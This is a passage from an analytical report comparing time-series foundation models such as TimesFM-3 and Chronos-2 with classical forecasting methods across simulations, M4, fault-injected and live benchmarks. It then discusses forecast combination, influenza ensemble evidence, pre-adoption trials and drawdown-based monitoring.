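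The winner's gains varied so widely across series that it may have done much worse than the naive forecast on many of them. This casts doubt on Goulet Coulombe's argument that methods which do well on many different series are unlikely to fail catastrophically on any one of them.

The ranking of methods depends on the error measure. ARIMA beats ETS on MASE but loses to it on OWA, and the contest winner has only the fourth-highest average gain on OWA. The contest averaged errors across all series before dividing by the benchmark's average error, whereas these figures average the gains calculated for each series.

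The Sharpe ratios are much lower than in the macroeconomic exercise, where BART's was 0.97. Much of the difference arises because a gain on a monthly M4 series covers only 18 forecasts, all made on a single date, while a gain in the macroeconomic exercise averages the errors from about 50 or 60 quarters. Pooling fifty unrelated M4 series into one setting would reduce the standard deviation of the winner's gain from 71 to about 10 points and raise its Sharpe ratio to about 1.15.

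Macroeconomic methods also differ from the M4 entries in that average gain and risk can rank them quite differently. Macroeconomic methods can use hundreds of predictors, and a shock such as the pandemic affects every target at once. M4 series cover many fields and periods, and the entries mostly used each series' own history. The published M4 table also covers only 15 methods, so it may omit the entries that failed most often.

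### Overlap between training and test data

Pretrained models, unlike ARIMA and Theta, may have been trained on the same series that researchers later use to test them, in which case a low error may partly reflect memorised values. Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, examined 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 such models. Ebrahim and colleagues report that only about 6% of the datasets were missing from every model's training data, and that an overlap of 0.1% could move a model's percentage error by 8 to 29 points. A dataset is excluded from the 6% if even one of the 22 models trained on it, so the share that is clean for any particular model is probably much higher.

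It is hard to tell whether M4 is a fair test for these models. Amazon trained the original Chronos models on the monthly M4 series but left out the 18 months of the official test. Google's documented training sources for its newest model, TimesFM-3, exclude the monthly M4 series but include artificial series that Google has not described in detail.

Ebrahim and colleagues generated new series for their main test, so TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised them, although Google may have trained it on similar artificial series.

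### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters. Ebrahim and colleagues compared it with classical methods on 7,200 series from nine processes:

- Five follow ARIMA or exponential-smoothing models, and two of these are seasonal.
- One has a sudden, lasting jump in level.
- One grows and then levels off.
- One imitates a product that sells in about 30% of periods.
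- One is an autoregression whose volatility comes in bursts.

The simulation used 200 series from each of nine processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 36 scenarios. Every method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods used automatic settings and received the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. The table gives each method's average MASE as a multiple of the lowest in the same scenario, so the worst-scenario column is the worst-case ratio.

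| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Where the worst occurred | Worst, without the two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 observations | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations | 1.62 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 observations | 4.69 |
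| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Growth that levels off, 48 observations | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's in every scenario, whereas every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one. These figures are averages over 200 series, so TimesFM-3 could do much worse than 1.31 times on a single series. It was significantly more accurate than automatic ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly less accurate in 9.

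ARIMA and ETS failed worst on seasonal series with 24 observations, which cover only two seasonal cycles. On these series, the automatic software almost always chose a model without a seasonal pattern. Even when an exponential-smoothing process generated the series, two cycles were too few to fit the right type of model, and ETS had an MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. Without the two-cycle scenarios, automatic ARIMA's worst-case ratio falls to 1.62. Someone with two years of monthly data can avoid this failure without a neural network by using the seasonal naive forecast.

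The 2.22 also depends on including the seasonal naive forecast in the comparison. In a later version of the test, the classical methods had to detect seasonality for themselves. They could not do so with 24 observations, so the seasonal naive forecast became a plain naive one and its MASE in that scenario rose from 1.09 to 4.26. ARIMA's MASE stayed at 2.30, but its worst-case ratio dropped to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, because the best method in that scenario was now TimesFM-3 at 1.45.

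In other versions of the experiment, Ebrahim and colleagues drew the parameters of each process at random and added outliers or more extreme shocks. TimesFM-3's worst-case ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest among the classical methods was between 2.09 and 2.32, so its advantage doesn't depend on one choice of parameters. However, they chose the worst-case ratio as a summary only after setting the rules of the experiment, and none of the five predictions they had written down beforehand held without qualification.

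Automatic ARIMA clearly beat TimesFM-3 on seasonal ARIMA series with at least four cycles, with 21–24% lower error. These series suit ARIMA by design. An ARIMA model given the correct form, with only its coefficients left to estimate, beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data. Much of automatic ARIMA's weakness on short series therefore comes from choosing the wrong form, so an analyst who can identify the right form has less to gain from TimesFM-3.

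For the product that rarely sells, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22–27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but forecasting zero in every period gave an even lower MASE. The model's point forecast is its median, which for such a product is close to zero and far too low for planning stock. Using the average of the model's forecast percentiles instead removed nearly all of this bias. The resulting forecast was about as accurate as the average of past sales.

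### Other pretrained models

The four other pretrained models in the simulation had higher worst-case ratios: 2.18 for Google's earlier TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for NX-AI's TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Automatic ARIMA's was 2.22. In the median scenario, all of these models except Chronos-Bolt were within 2–4% of the best method, so a typical result would not have shown the difference. TimesFM-2.5 was the best method in seven scenarios.

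The public leaderboards for GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME rank pretrained models by their scores on fixed collections of past data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chronos-2 ranked first on all three, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. The three benchmarks give very similar rankings for average performance, but Chronos-2's worst case in the simulation was worse than ARIMA's.

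In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the forecasting models Chronos-2, Moirai and Datadog's Toto on very simple patterns generated from 28 processes, including straight lines, sine waves and exponential growth. All three models flattened exponential growth and tended to pull forecasts back towards the historical average.

All three also failed to make good use of leading indicators, which are series that move before the target does. In one test, the researchers gave Chronos-2 a random walk to forecast, along with a copy that ran ahead of it. The copy contained the values to be forecast, but Chronos-2's error relative to a naive forecast fell only from 1.02 to 0.98.

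The weakness was smaller on a real example, the flow of the Delaware River at two points about 100 miles apart. Adding the upstream readings reduced Chronos-2's MASE by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. They reduced the MASE of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, which left the two models almost equally accurate. An economist who relies on leading indicators should still test whether a pretrained model benefits from them.

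Ghoroghchian and colleagues then trained Chronos-2 further on their simple patterns. Training on exponential growth alone improved its forecasts of such series by more than 50% on several measures. Training on all the patterns together brought only marginal gains, and the model still made poor use of leading indicators.

Google licenses the weights of TimesFM-3, the one pretrained model that did well, for non-commercial use only, so a business would need a separate agreement to use it. TimesFM-2.5 has a permissive licence but a much higher worst-case ratio. Computing time is less of an obstacle. On 200 seasonal series, TimesFM-3 took about 0.05 seconds per series on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.4 seconds for automatic ARIMA on a single core.

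### Longer horizons and real data

TimesFM-3 loses its advantage at long horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues generated the nine processes again and forecast 48 steps ahead. The table gives worst-case ratios for each block of steps, excluding the process that levels off.

| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
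| Chronos-2 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Automatic ETS | 3.49 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.87 |

The failure was far worse on the omitted process. The series with 200 observations had flattened out near a value of 200 before the forecasts began, and the series stayed there. TimesFM-3's average forecast nevertheless fell to 128 by step 48, and TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast declines. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, about 7.5 times the naive forecast's 1.11. ARIMA's MASE was about 2.3 times the naive forecast's. Someone who uses TimesFM-3 beyond two years of monthly data should compare the forecast with the latest level before relying on it.

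On the 1,000 monthly M4 series, TimesFM-3's OWA was 14% below the benchmark's, slightly better than automatic ARIMA's 11%. That is level with the entries that finished fifth to seventh in the 2018 contest. Four contest entries beat every pretrained model. The series are long, with a median of 281 observations.

TimesFM-3's advantage on short histories also appeared in real data. When each method received only the last 24 observations of each M4 series, TimesFM-3's MASE was 1.05 and automatic ARIMA's was 1.18. With the full history, the figures were 0.93 and 0.94. TiRex did slightly better than TimesFM-3 in both cases.

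The simulation is useful for finding kinds of failure, but not for choosing a method for a particular real series. Ebrahim and colleagues found the ten simulated series most similar to each M4 series and used them to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was only 0.06.

The last check used 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.54, compared with 0.61 for TimesFM-3. Their medians were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.43. TimesFM-3 did much worse on a few series, such as short-term interest rates, where it forecast that the 2024 cuts would continue much further than they did.

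The only statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods was its lead over the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-3 did slightly better than ARIMA on M4 and slightly worse on these newer data, as one would expect if contamination had helped it on M4. But the two sets of series differ in many other ways, and each method made only one 18-month forecast per economic series.

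### Damaged input

The simulated series contained no recording errors. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that real failures often involve several linked problems. Their example is the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when demand for heating reached a record while generators froze and sensors failed. Adding random noise to a test set doesn't reproduce an event like that.

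A related benchmark by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, applies four kinds of artificial fault to six standard datasets on energy, electricity use and weather:

- a spike or shift in one series, with its timing distorted
- a break in the usual relationship between series, each of which still looks plausible alone
- a change in trend, seasonality and volatility, combined with blocks of missing data
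- a faulty sensor whose errors spread to other series and cause further gaps

Each model received 336 past values and forecast the next 96. The researchers put the faults only in the past values, in the parts that mattered most for the forecast. The robustness ratio is a model's squared error with the faults divided by its squared error without them, averaged over the datasets. The table also gives each model's squared error relative to the naive forecast's, calculated from the published averages.

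| Model | Error relative to naive, clean input | Error relative to naive, damaged input | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.42 | 1.26 | 555 |
| Chronos | 0.50 | 1.28 | 513 |
| Moirai | 0.55 | 1.18 | 366 |
| iTransformer | 0.43 | 0.64 | 272 |
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 106 |
| N-BEATS | 0.36 | 0.17 | 55 |
| GRU | 0.55 | 0.006 | 1.1 |
| LSTM | 0.59 | 0.006 | 1.1 |

The three pretrained models had the worst robustness ratios of all 21 models. They clearly beat the naive forecast on clean input but did worse than it on damaged input. This test used an earlier version of TimesFM than TimesFM-3, so the result does not contradict the simulation.

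The ranking depends on how one averages. By median percentage increase in error, iTransformer, a Transformer trained separately on each dataset, came last, while TimesFM came 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th. The pretrained models ranked last on the robustness ratio because of a few extreme cases. Those cases give an adopter worried about rare but severe failures good reason to look at the average as well as the median.

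The first two kinds of fault raised the median error of every model by at most 18%, while a change of regime with missing data raised TimesFM's by about 87,000%. Under the first two kinds, the models ranked almost the same on damaged data as on clean data, with correlations above 0.92. Under the other two, the correlations were close to zero, so accuracy on clean data did not predict which models would do well on damaged data.

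False readings hardly affected LSTM and GRU, two older kinds of neural network that process a series one step at a time. Their internal state stays between −1 and 1 however extreme the input is, which probably limits how far a false reading can move the forecast. But on clean data they ranked only 14th and 12th of the 21 models, so an adopter would give up some accuracy in ordinary periods.

Zhao, Xu and Xue also see artificial faults as a defence against contamination, because a model may have trained on the original series but not on the damaged version. The defence is incomplete because TS-Fault still uses the original outcomes as forecast targets, so a model that had memorised them could benefit.

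### Changes from week to week

A live benchmark avoids memorised outcomes by requiring forecasts before the outcomes exist. Wen and colleagues' benchmark collects new data from public sources such as weather stations, river gauges and financial markets. Their main results cover ten datasets from 1 June to 1 July 2026. A model may still have seen earlier values of a series in training. For example, the benchmark includes Wikipedia page views, and Google trained TimesFM-2.5 on earlier page views.

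The benchmark scores probability forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to a full distribution and equals it for a single-number forecast. Lower scores are better. The table gives average ranks among twelve methods.

| Method | Average rank, RMSE | Average rank, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 4.70 |
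| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |

TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank for point forecasts but ranked below ARIMA for probability forecasts. Toto ranked last of the twelve on RMSE but second on CRPS. Wen and colleagues interpret the live CRPS ranking as evidence that models that lead static benchmarks are less robust in real use.

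Scoring may also explain the drop in the live ranking. The benchmark treats a single-number forecast as completely certain, which usually gives it a poor CRPS. TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and TiRex would get scores like these if the software failed to collect their full distributions. On the 101 US economic series, their probability forecasts were about as good as ARIMA's or better, so the drop should be treated with caution.

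The sample is also small. With twelve methods and ten datasets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 5.3 to be significantly different at the 5% level under the Nemenyi test, a standard test for differences in average rank. The CRPS gap between Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 is large enough, but most of the others are not.

Wen and colleagues report the standard deviation of each model's daily scores as well as the average. Moirai-2.0 was the steadiest by average rank. Toto had a good average CRPS, but its scores varied a lot from day to day, and its average rank for steadiness was only 10.5.

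In separate CRPS rankings for each of weeks 27 to 30, the lead moved between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, none of which was among the top four on CRPS in the main table. Under standard week numbering, week 27 began on 29 June, so the weekly rankings mostly cover July and the main table covers June. The ranking may have changed that quickly, or the two analyses may have calculated it differently.

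A change in the leading method is weak evidence that the data have changed. If four methods were equally good and luck decided each week's winner, the same method would lead four weeks in a row only one time in 64. One week's leader is therefore a poor choice for the next month.

### A new series, a bad reading or a later date

These tests measure different kinds of robustness. The simulation tests a method on new series with correct readings, TS-Fault tests it on familiar series with wrong readings, and the live benchmark follows the same sources over time. A good result on one test may not carry over to the others, and in one case the same behaviour helps on one test and hurts on another.

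Suppose a reading that has stayed near 100 jumps to 130. If the jump is real and lasting, the best forecast is 130, and if the meter is faulty, it is 100. A forecaster who puts the probability of a fault at p, and wants the lowest expected squared error, should forecast

130 − 30p

With p = 0.2, the forecast is 124 and its expected squared error is 144, excluding ordinary noise. Always trusting the meter would give an error of 180, and always ignoring it would give 720.

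Every jump in the simulated series with a jump in level was real, so p, the share of jumps that are errors, was zero. In TS-Fault, the outcomes always followed the undamaged series, so p was one. A method that adapts quickly to a new level will do well in the simulation and badly in TS-Fault, even if it reacts sensibly in both. Adopters should estimate p for their own data and give more weight to the test with the closer value. Cleaning the data before forecasting would also make the TS-Fault results less relevant.

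Because next year's data aren't available yet, an adopter can rank the methods separately in several past periods and see whether the order holds. If it doesn't, a small difference in average accuracy is a poor reason to prefer one method.

### Where each method held up and where it failed

No single method held up in every kind of test. For monthly data up to a year ahead, TimesFM-3 is the best-supported choice for avoiding large failures on short or varied series, if its licence permits the use. Automatic ARIMA is the stronger choice for a clearly seasonal series with at least four years of history. The table also includes the methods from the US macroeconomic exercises.

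| Method | Held up | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Simulated series up to 24 steps ahead; M4 series with short histories | Series that had levelled off, at long horizons; point forecasts of products that rarely sell |
| Automatic ARIMA | Seasonal series with four or more cycles; US economic series in 2025–2026 | Seasonal series with only two cycles; damaged input |
| Automatic ETS | Seasonal exponential-smoothing series with four or more cycles | Seasonal series with only two cycles; damaged input |
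| Theta | The M3 competition | Series whose seasonal pattern drifts |
| Seasonal naive | Seasonal series with only two cycles; series that had levelled off | Series that are still growing; M4 on average |
| M4 winner | Monthly M4 series on average | Many single M4 series |
| Chronos-2 | Average scores on three static benchmarks | Simulated worst cases; exponential growth; leading indicators |
| Moirai | Live probability forecasts in June 2026 (version 2.0) | Damaged input (earlier version); exponential growth |
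| LSTM and GRU | Damaged input | Accuracy on clean data, where they were mid-table |
| BART | Point forecasts in 19 of 20 US settings | Density forecasts of unemployment and inflation |
| TabPFN | US GDP growth and unemployment | US inflation and housing starts |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | US GDP growth and inflation, 2007–2019 | Short-horizon inflation forecasts after 2021 |

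## Limiting the loss after adoption

Every method in these tests failed somewhere, so an adopter should expect the chosen one to fail at some point. The simplest precaution is to average the new method's forecast with the benchmark's instead of replacing the benchmark.

### Averaging the new method with the benchmark

Write ŷ_b for the benchmark's forecast, ŷ_m for the new method's, and e_b and e_m for their errors. The error of the equal-weight average is (e_b + e_m) ÷ 2, and its square is

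((e_b + e_m) ÷ 2)² = (e_b² + e_m²) ÷ 2 − (ŷ_b − ŷ_m)² ÷ 4

Because the square is convex, the average forecast's squared error in every period is at most the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors. Measured in squared error, the average therefore keeps at least half of any gain from the new method and takes on at most half of any loss. The same is true over any run of quarters, so the average's maximum drawdown is at most half the new method's.

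The neural network that forecast GDP growth four quarters ahead had an error ratio of 0.88 up to 2019 and 1.46 up to 2022. These are ratios of RMSEs, so they have to be squared first:

Up to 2019: √((1 + 0.88²) ÷ 2) = 0.94

Up to 2022: √((1 + 1.46²) ÷ 2) = 1.25

Averaging the network's forecasts with the autoregression's would have given an error at least 6% smaller than the autoregression's in the first case and at most 25% larger in the second. The second limit can be tightened because two forecasts with errors of different sizes must disagree. Allowing for the smallest possible disagreement, the average's error is at most 1.23 times the autoregression's, which is the midpoint between 1 and the ratio of the network's error to the autoregression's.

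Further disagreement between the two forecasts lowers the average's error below these limits. If both errors average zero and have correlation ρ, the average's error ratio is √(1 + r² + 2ρr) ÷ 2, where r is the new method's ratio.

| Correlation between the errors | Average's ratio if r = 0.88 | Average's ratio if r = 1.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.07 |
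| 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The average is more accurate than the network, even in the period when the network did well, if the correlation is below about 0.75. It is also more accurate than the autoregression, even in the period when the network failed, if the correlation is below about 0.3.

Averaging a new method's forecast equally with the benchmark's at least halves any loss, but sets no fixed limit on it. Kernel ridge regression's RMSE for unemployment one quarter ahead after the pandemic was 3.1 times the benchmark's, so the average's RMSE could have been as much as 2.05 times the benchmark's. A cautious adopter can give the new method a smaller weight w, which limits the combined forecast's RMSE to 1 + w(r − 1) times the benchmark's, where r is the ratio of the new method's RMSE to the benchmark's. With w = 0.2, the network's 46% loss becomes at most 9%, but its 12% gain guarantees an improvement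 of only 2.4%.

For density forecasts, probably the easiest way to limit the loss is to average the benchmark's probability density, p, with the new method's, q. The average is at least p ÷ 2, so its log score is at most −log p + log 2. That is at most 0.69 worse than the benchmark's score, however overconfident the new method is. Averaging with the best autoregression would have cut BART's loss of 2.05 on unemployment and DeepAR's loss of 4.32 on GDP growth to 0.69 or less.

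### Evidence on combinations

The arithmetic guarantees a smaller loss, but it doesn't show whether a combination will be more accurate than the best single method. Hibon and Evgeniou compared the two on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition in *To combine or not to combine* (2005). On average, the best single methods did as well as the best combinations, but nobody could have known which methods were best before seeing the outcomes. When Hibon and Evgeniou used a simple rule to choose in advance, the combinations it picked were significantly more accurate than the single methods it picked, and their accuracy varied less. They concluded that the advantage of combining is lower risk.

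*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression. Combinations of these forecasts often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, were the least sensitive to the recent performance of the individual forecasts. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with the standard theory, which assumes that relationships stay constant.

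*Forecasting Output and Inflation*, an earlier study by the same pair, suggests a reason. A predictor's success in one period seemed unrelated to its usefulness in a later one, so predictors favored for their recent success had mostly been lucky.

Combining also improved forecasts of the equity premium, where Welch and Goyal's single-variable regressions had failed. In *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) averaged the forecasts from such regressions and beat the historical average consistently over time, by statistically and economically significant amounts. They attribute part of the gain to combination using information from many variables while making the forecasts much less volatile. For monthly German stock returns from 1973 to 2012, however, combinations did not reliably beat the historical average.

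An adopter often has just two forecasts to combine, one from the benchmark and one from a more elaborate model. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, studied this case when the larger model contains the smaller one. In their simulations and applications, the two approaches that most consistently reduced mean squared error were a simple average of the two forecasts and a Bayesian estimate of the larger model, which shrinks its coefficients.

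### Live forecasts of epidemics

Most of this evidence comes from tests on past data, but epidemic forecasting hubs collect forecasts before the outcomes occur. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs an influenza hub called FluSight. Each week, about 30 academic and industry teams forecast hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. CDC then combines their forecasts into an ensemble by taking the equally weighted median.

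Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested whether CDC could forecast better by giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. They built three weighted medians and three weighted means, with weights based on the last two, four or six weeks of scores and capped at 30% per team. The table gives each version's weighted interval score, an extension of the absolute error to prediction intervals, divided by the score of the equal-weight median, so values below 1 are better than the median. The baseline repeats the last observed week and adds a range of uncertainty.

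| Method | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.66 |
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
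| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

The equal-weight median beat the baseline in all six columns, by 26% to 44%. No weighted version beat the equal-weight median nationally in all three seasons. The three weighted means did far worse than the baseline in 2022–23, probably because a single extreme forecast can shift a mean much more than a median.

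Frutos and colleagues conclude that no weighted version was consistently better and that the equal-weight median may be the one to keep for now. That is fair for the national forecasts, but for the states both two-week versions beat the median in every season, by between 2% and 13%. Three seasons are too few to establish that they are better, and these two were the best of six versions, but a state health department would have reason to keep testing them.

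The ensemble is rarely the most accurate forecast in a given season. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* puts it among the top performers every year. But in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, it ranked 8th of 32 in 2023–24 and 20th of 42 in 2024–25, in a comparison that included some forecasts made after the event. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the best single influenza model had a score about 9% lower (better) than the ensemble's. The ensemble is useful because its users don't have to guess which model will be best.

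Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, tested how many models an ensemble needs. Using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in five European countries from March 2021 to March 2022, they scored the median of every possible group of models with enough shared dates. Larger groups were more accurate on average, and their results varied less. Four models were enough to get most of the improvement, and with few exceptions groups of four or more beat the naive baseline.

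Using only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks gave no consistent improvement, and it more often made forecasts of deaths worse. Becker and colleagues recommend collecting four to six models and taking the unweighted median of their forecasts.

### When combinations fail

Averaging only removes errors that the members don't share. If M equally accurate methods have errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the mean squared error of their average is

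σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ M)

With ρ = 0.8, four methods reduce the RMSE by 8%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 11%. This is one likely reason the European gains tapered off so early.

Shared errors are largest when conditions change quickly. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, prediction intervals missed most often on 30 December 2023, at the peak of admissions. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) notes that accuracy also fell during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season. Adding teams will probably not fix this. Between February and early December 2026, the ensemble grew from 37 forecasts by 29 groups to 53 forecasts by 43 groups, but CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) still included the same warning about rapid changes.

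The US macroeconomic exercise had the same weakness. After the pandemic, nine of the ten methods forecast GDP growth one quarter ahead less accurately than the autoregression, so an average of those nine could easily have been less accurate too. Giving the benchmark a substantial weight in the average protects against a failure common to all the newer methods.

Petropoulos and colleagues advise combining diverse methods because, in theory, members that disagree should combine better. Becker and colleagues, however, found no clear link between the diversity of a group of models and its accuracy. One explanation is that disagreement lowers the squared error of the average when the forecasts are equally good, but in a real pool a model often stands apart because it is wrong. Becker and colleagues also had no near-identical models in their pool, so their finding does not show that duplicates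 are harmless. If three of five members were versions of the same random forest, the median could follow that forecast even when it was wrong.

Estimated weights are another source of failure. For two forecasts, the weight on the new method that minimises expected squared error is

w = (1 − ρr) ÷ (1 + r² − 2ρr)

With r = 0.88 and ρ = 0.8, the best weight w is 0.81, and the combination's error ratio is 0.87. Equal weights give 0.89, so the best weights lower the ratio by only about two percentage points. If the method's ratio then rises to 1.46 and the user keeps the weight of 0.81, the combination's ratio is 1.34, compared with 1.17 for equal weights. The weight is also hard to estimate. If a short sample had put r at 1.10 instead of 0.88, the formula would have given a weight of 0.27.

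Elliott (2011) works out limits on how much the best weights can improve on a plain average of forecasts. If errors in estimating the weights are enough to make the plain average more accurate, those gains must be small to begin with.

An ensemble can score worse than its members do on average. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the national ensemble's score for influenza was 58% better than the average of its members' scores, but for COVID-19 it was about 2% worse. An equal-weight average of the same members' forecasts could not have scored worse than their average, so the ensemble must have used different weights, a different rule or a changing set of members. COVID-19 admissions changed slowly that winter and the individual models forecast them well, which left little for an ensemble to improve.

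### A trial before adoption

A trial runs the new method beside the benchmark on the user's own targets and horizons, while the user still bases decisions on the benchmark. The user keeps the software version fixed, saves each forecast with its date, and uses only the data available on that date. The trial should include the equal-weight average as a third candidate, since the user may well adopt it.

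The influenza results show that a short trial can mislead. The weighted median based on six weeks of scores beat the equal-weight median in the first two seasons, both nationally and for the states. An agency that required two good seasons would have adopted it, but in the third season it did worse than the equal-weight median at both levels, by 8% and 1%.

For targets whose outcomes arrive infrequently, a trial of reasonable length can't confirm a gain. Suppose a method's average gain per period is 0.3 times the standard deviation of its gains, and that gains in different periods are independent. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² = 69 periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That is about 16 months of weekly forecasts or 17 years of quarterly ones.

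A trial of eight quarters can still catch a method that fails badly, but its pass rule shouldn't be demanding. With the same method, the average gain over eight outcomes is negative 20% of the time through bad luck. If the regional government in the earlier example required a positive average for each of its three targets, it would reject this good method about half the time. Pooling the three targets is more sensible because it cuts that risk to about 7% if their gains are independent.

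The government's written plan for its random forest might read:

- Replay the past first. Reject the method if its error is more than 20% above the autoregression's in any setting the government will use.
- Then run it live for eight quarters. Official forecasts continue to come from the autoregression.
- Pass if the average gain over all three targets is positive and no target's error ratio is above 1.2. Divide each target's squared errors by the autoregression's past average first, so that the units match.
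- End the trial early if the running total of gains falls by more than a fixed amount from its peak.
- After a pass, publish the equal-weight average for at least two years before considering a larger weight.

Long-horizon forecasts need a separate approval timetable. In eight quarters, the government would see seven outcomes for forecasts one quarter ahead, four for forecasts a year ahead, and none for forecasts eight quarters ahead. Several methods in the US exercise did well at one quarter and badly at four, so good results at short horizons don't justify approving a method at long ones. The government should keep using the autoregression for eight-quarter forecasts until the new method has a record at that horizon.

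The 1.2 limit can also lead the government to reject a good method. With only a handful of outcomes, a good method's ratio can exceed 1.2 by chance, especially when the benchmark forecasts a quiet period almost perfectly, as it did for US unemployment after 2021. To avoid rejecting a method over differences too small to matter, the government could add a second condition in the target's own units, such as an average miss at least 0.2 percentage points larger than the autoregression's.

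### Monitoring a method in use

The most useful chart after adoption is the running total of gains in accuracy, measured by squared error. Users should plot the gains of the new method alone, even if they publish an average of its forecast and another, because averaging hides half of the deterioration.

Under a drawdown limit, the user stops relying on the method when the chart's running total has fallen by a set amount from its highest point. In the invented 14-quarter series below, the method is better than the benchmark on average for the first eight quarters, then becomes worse after a change in the economy.

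| Quarter | Gain | Running total | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| 14 | −2 | −2 | 7 |

With a limit of 3, the user stops in quarter 5 on a false alarm and misses the 5 points the method gains over the next three quarters. A limit of 4 avoids the false alarm and stops the method in quarter 12, the fourth quarter after the change. A limit of 6 stops it only in quarter 14, after a fall of 7. We can identify 4 as the best of these limits only because we can see the whole series.

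A user choosing a limit in advance can estimate how often it will go wrong. The drawdown rule works like the cumulative sum chart that factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, and a standard approximation gives its average waiting time. Measure gains in units of their own standard deviation, let d be the average loss per quarter (negative while the method is helping), and let b be the limit plus 1.17. If gains are independent and normally distributed, the average number of quarters before the rule stops the method is about

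(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) ÷ 2d²

The table applies this to a method that gains 0.3 a quarter while it works.

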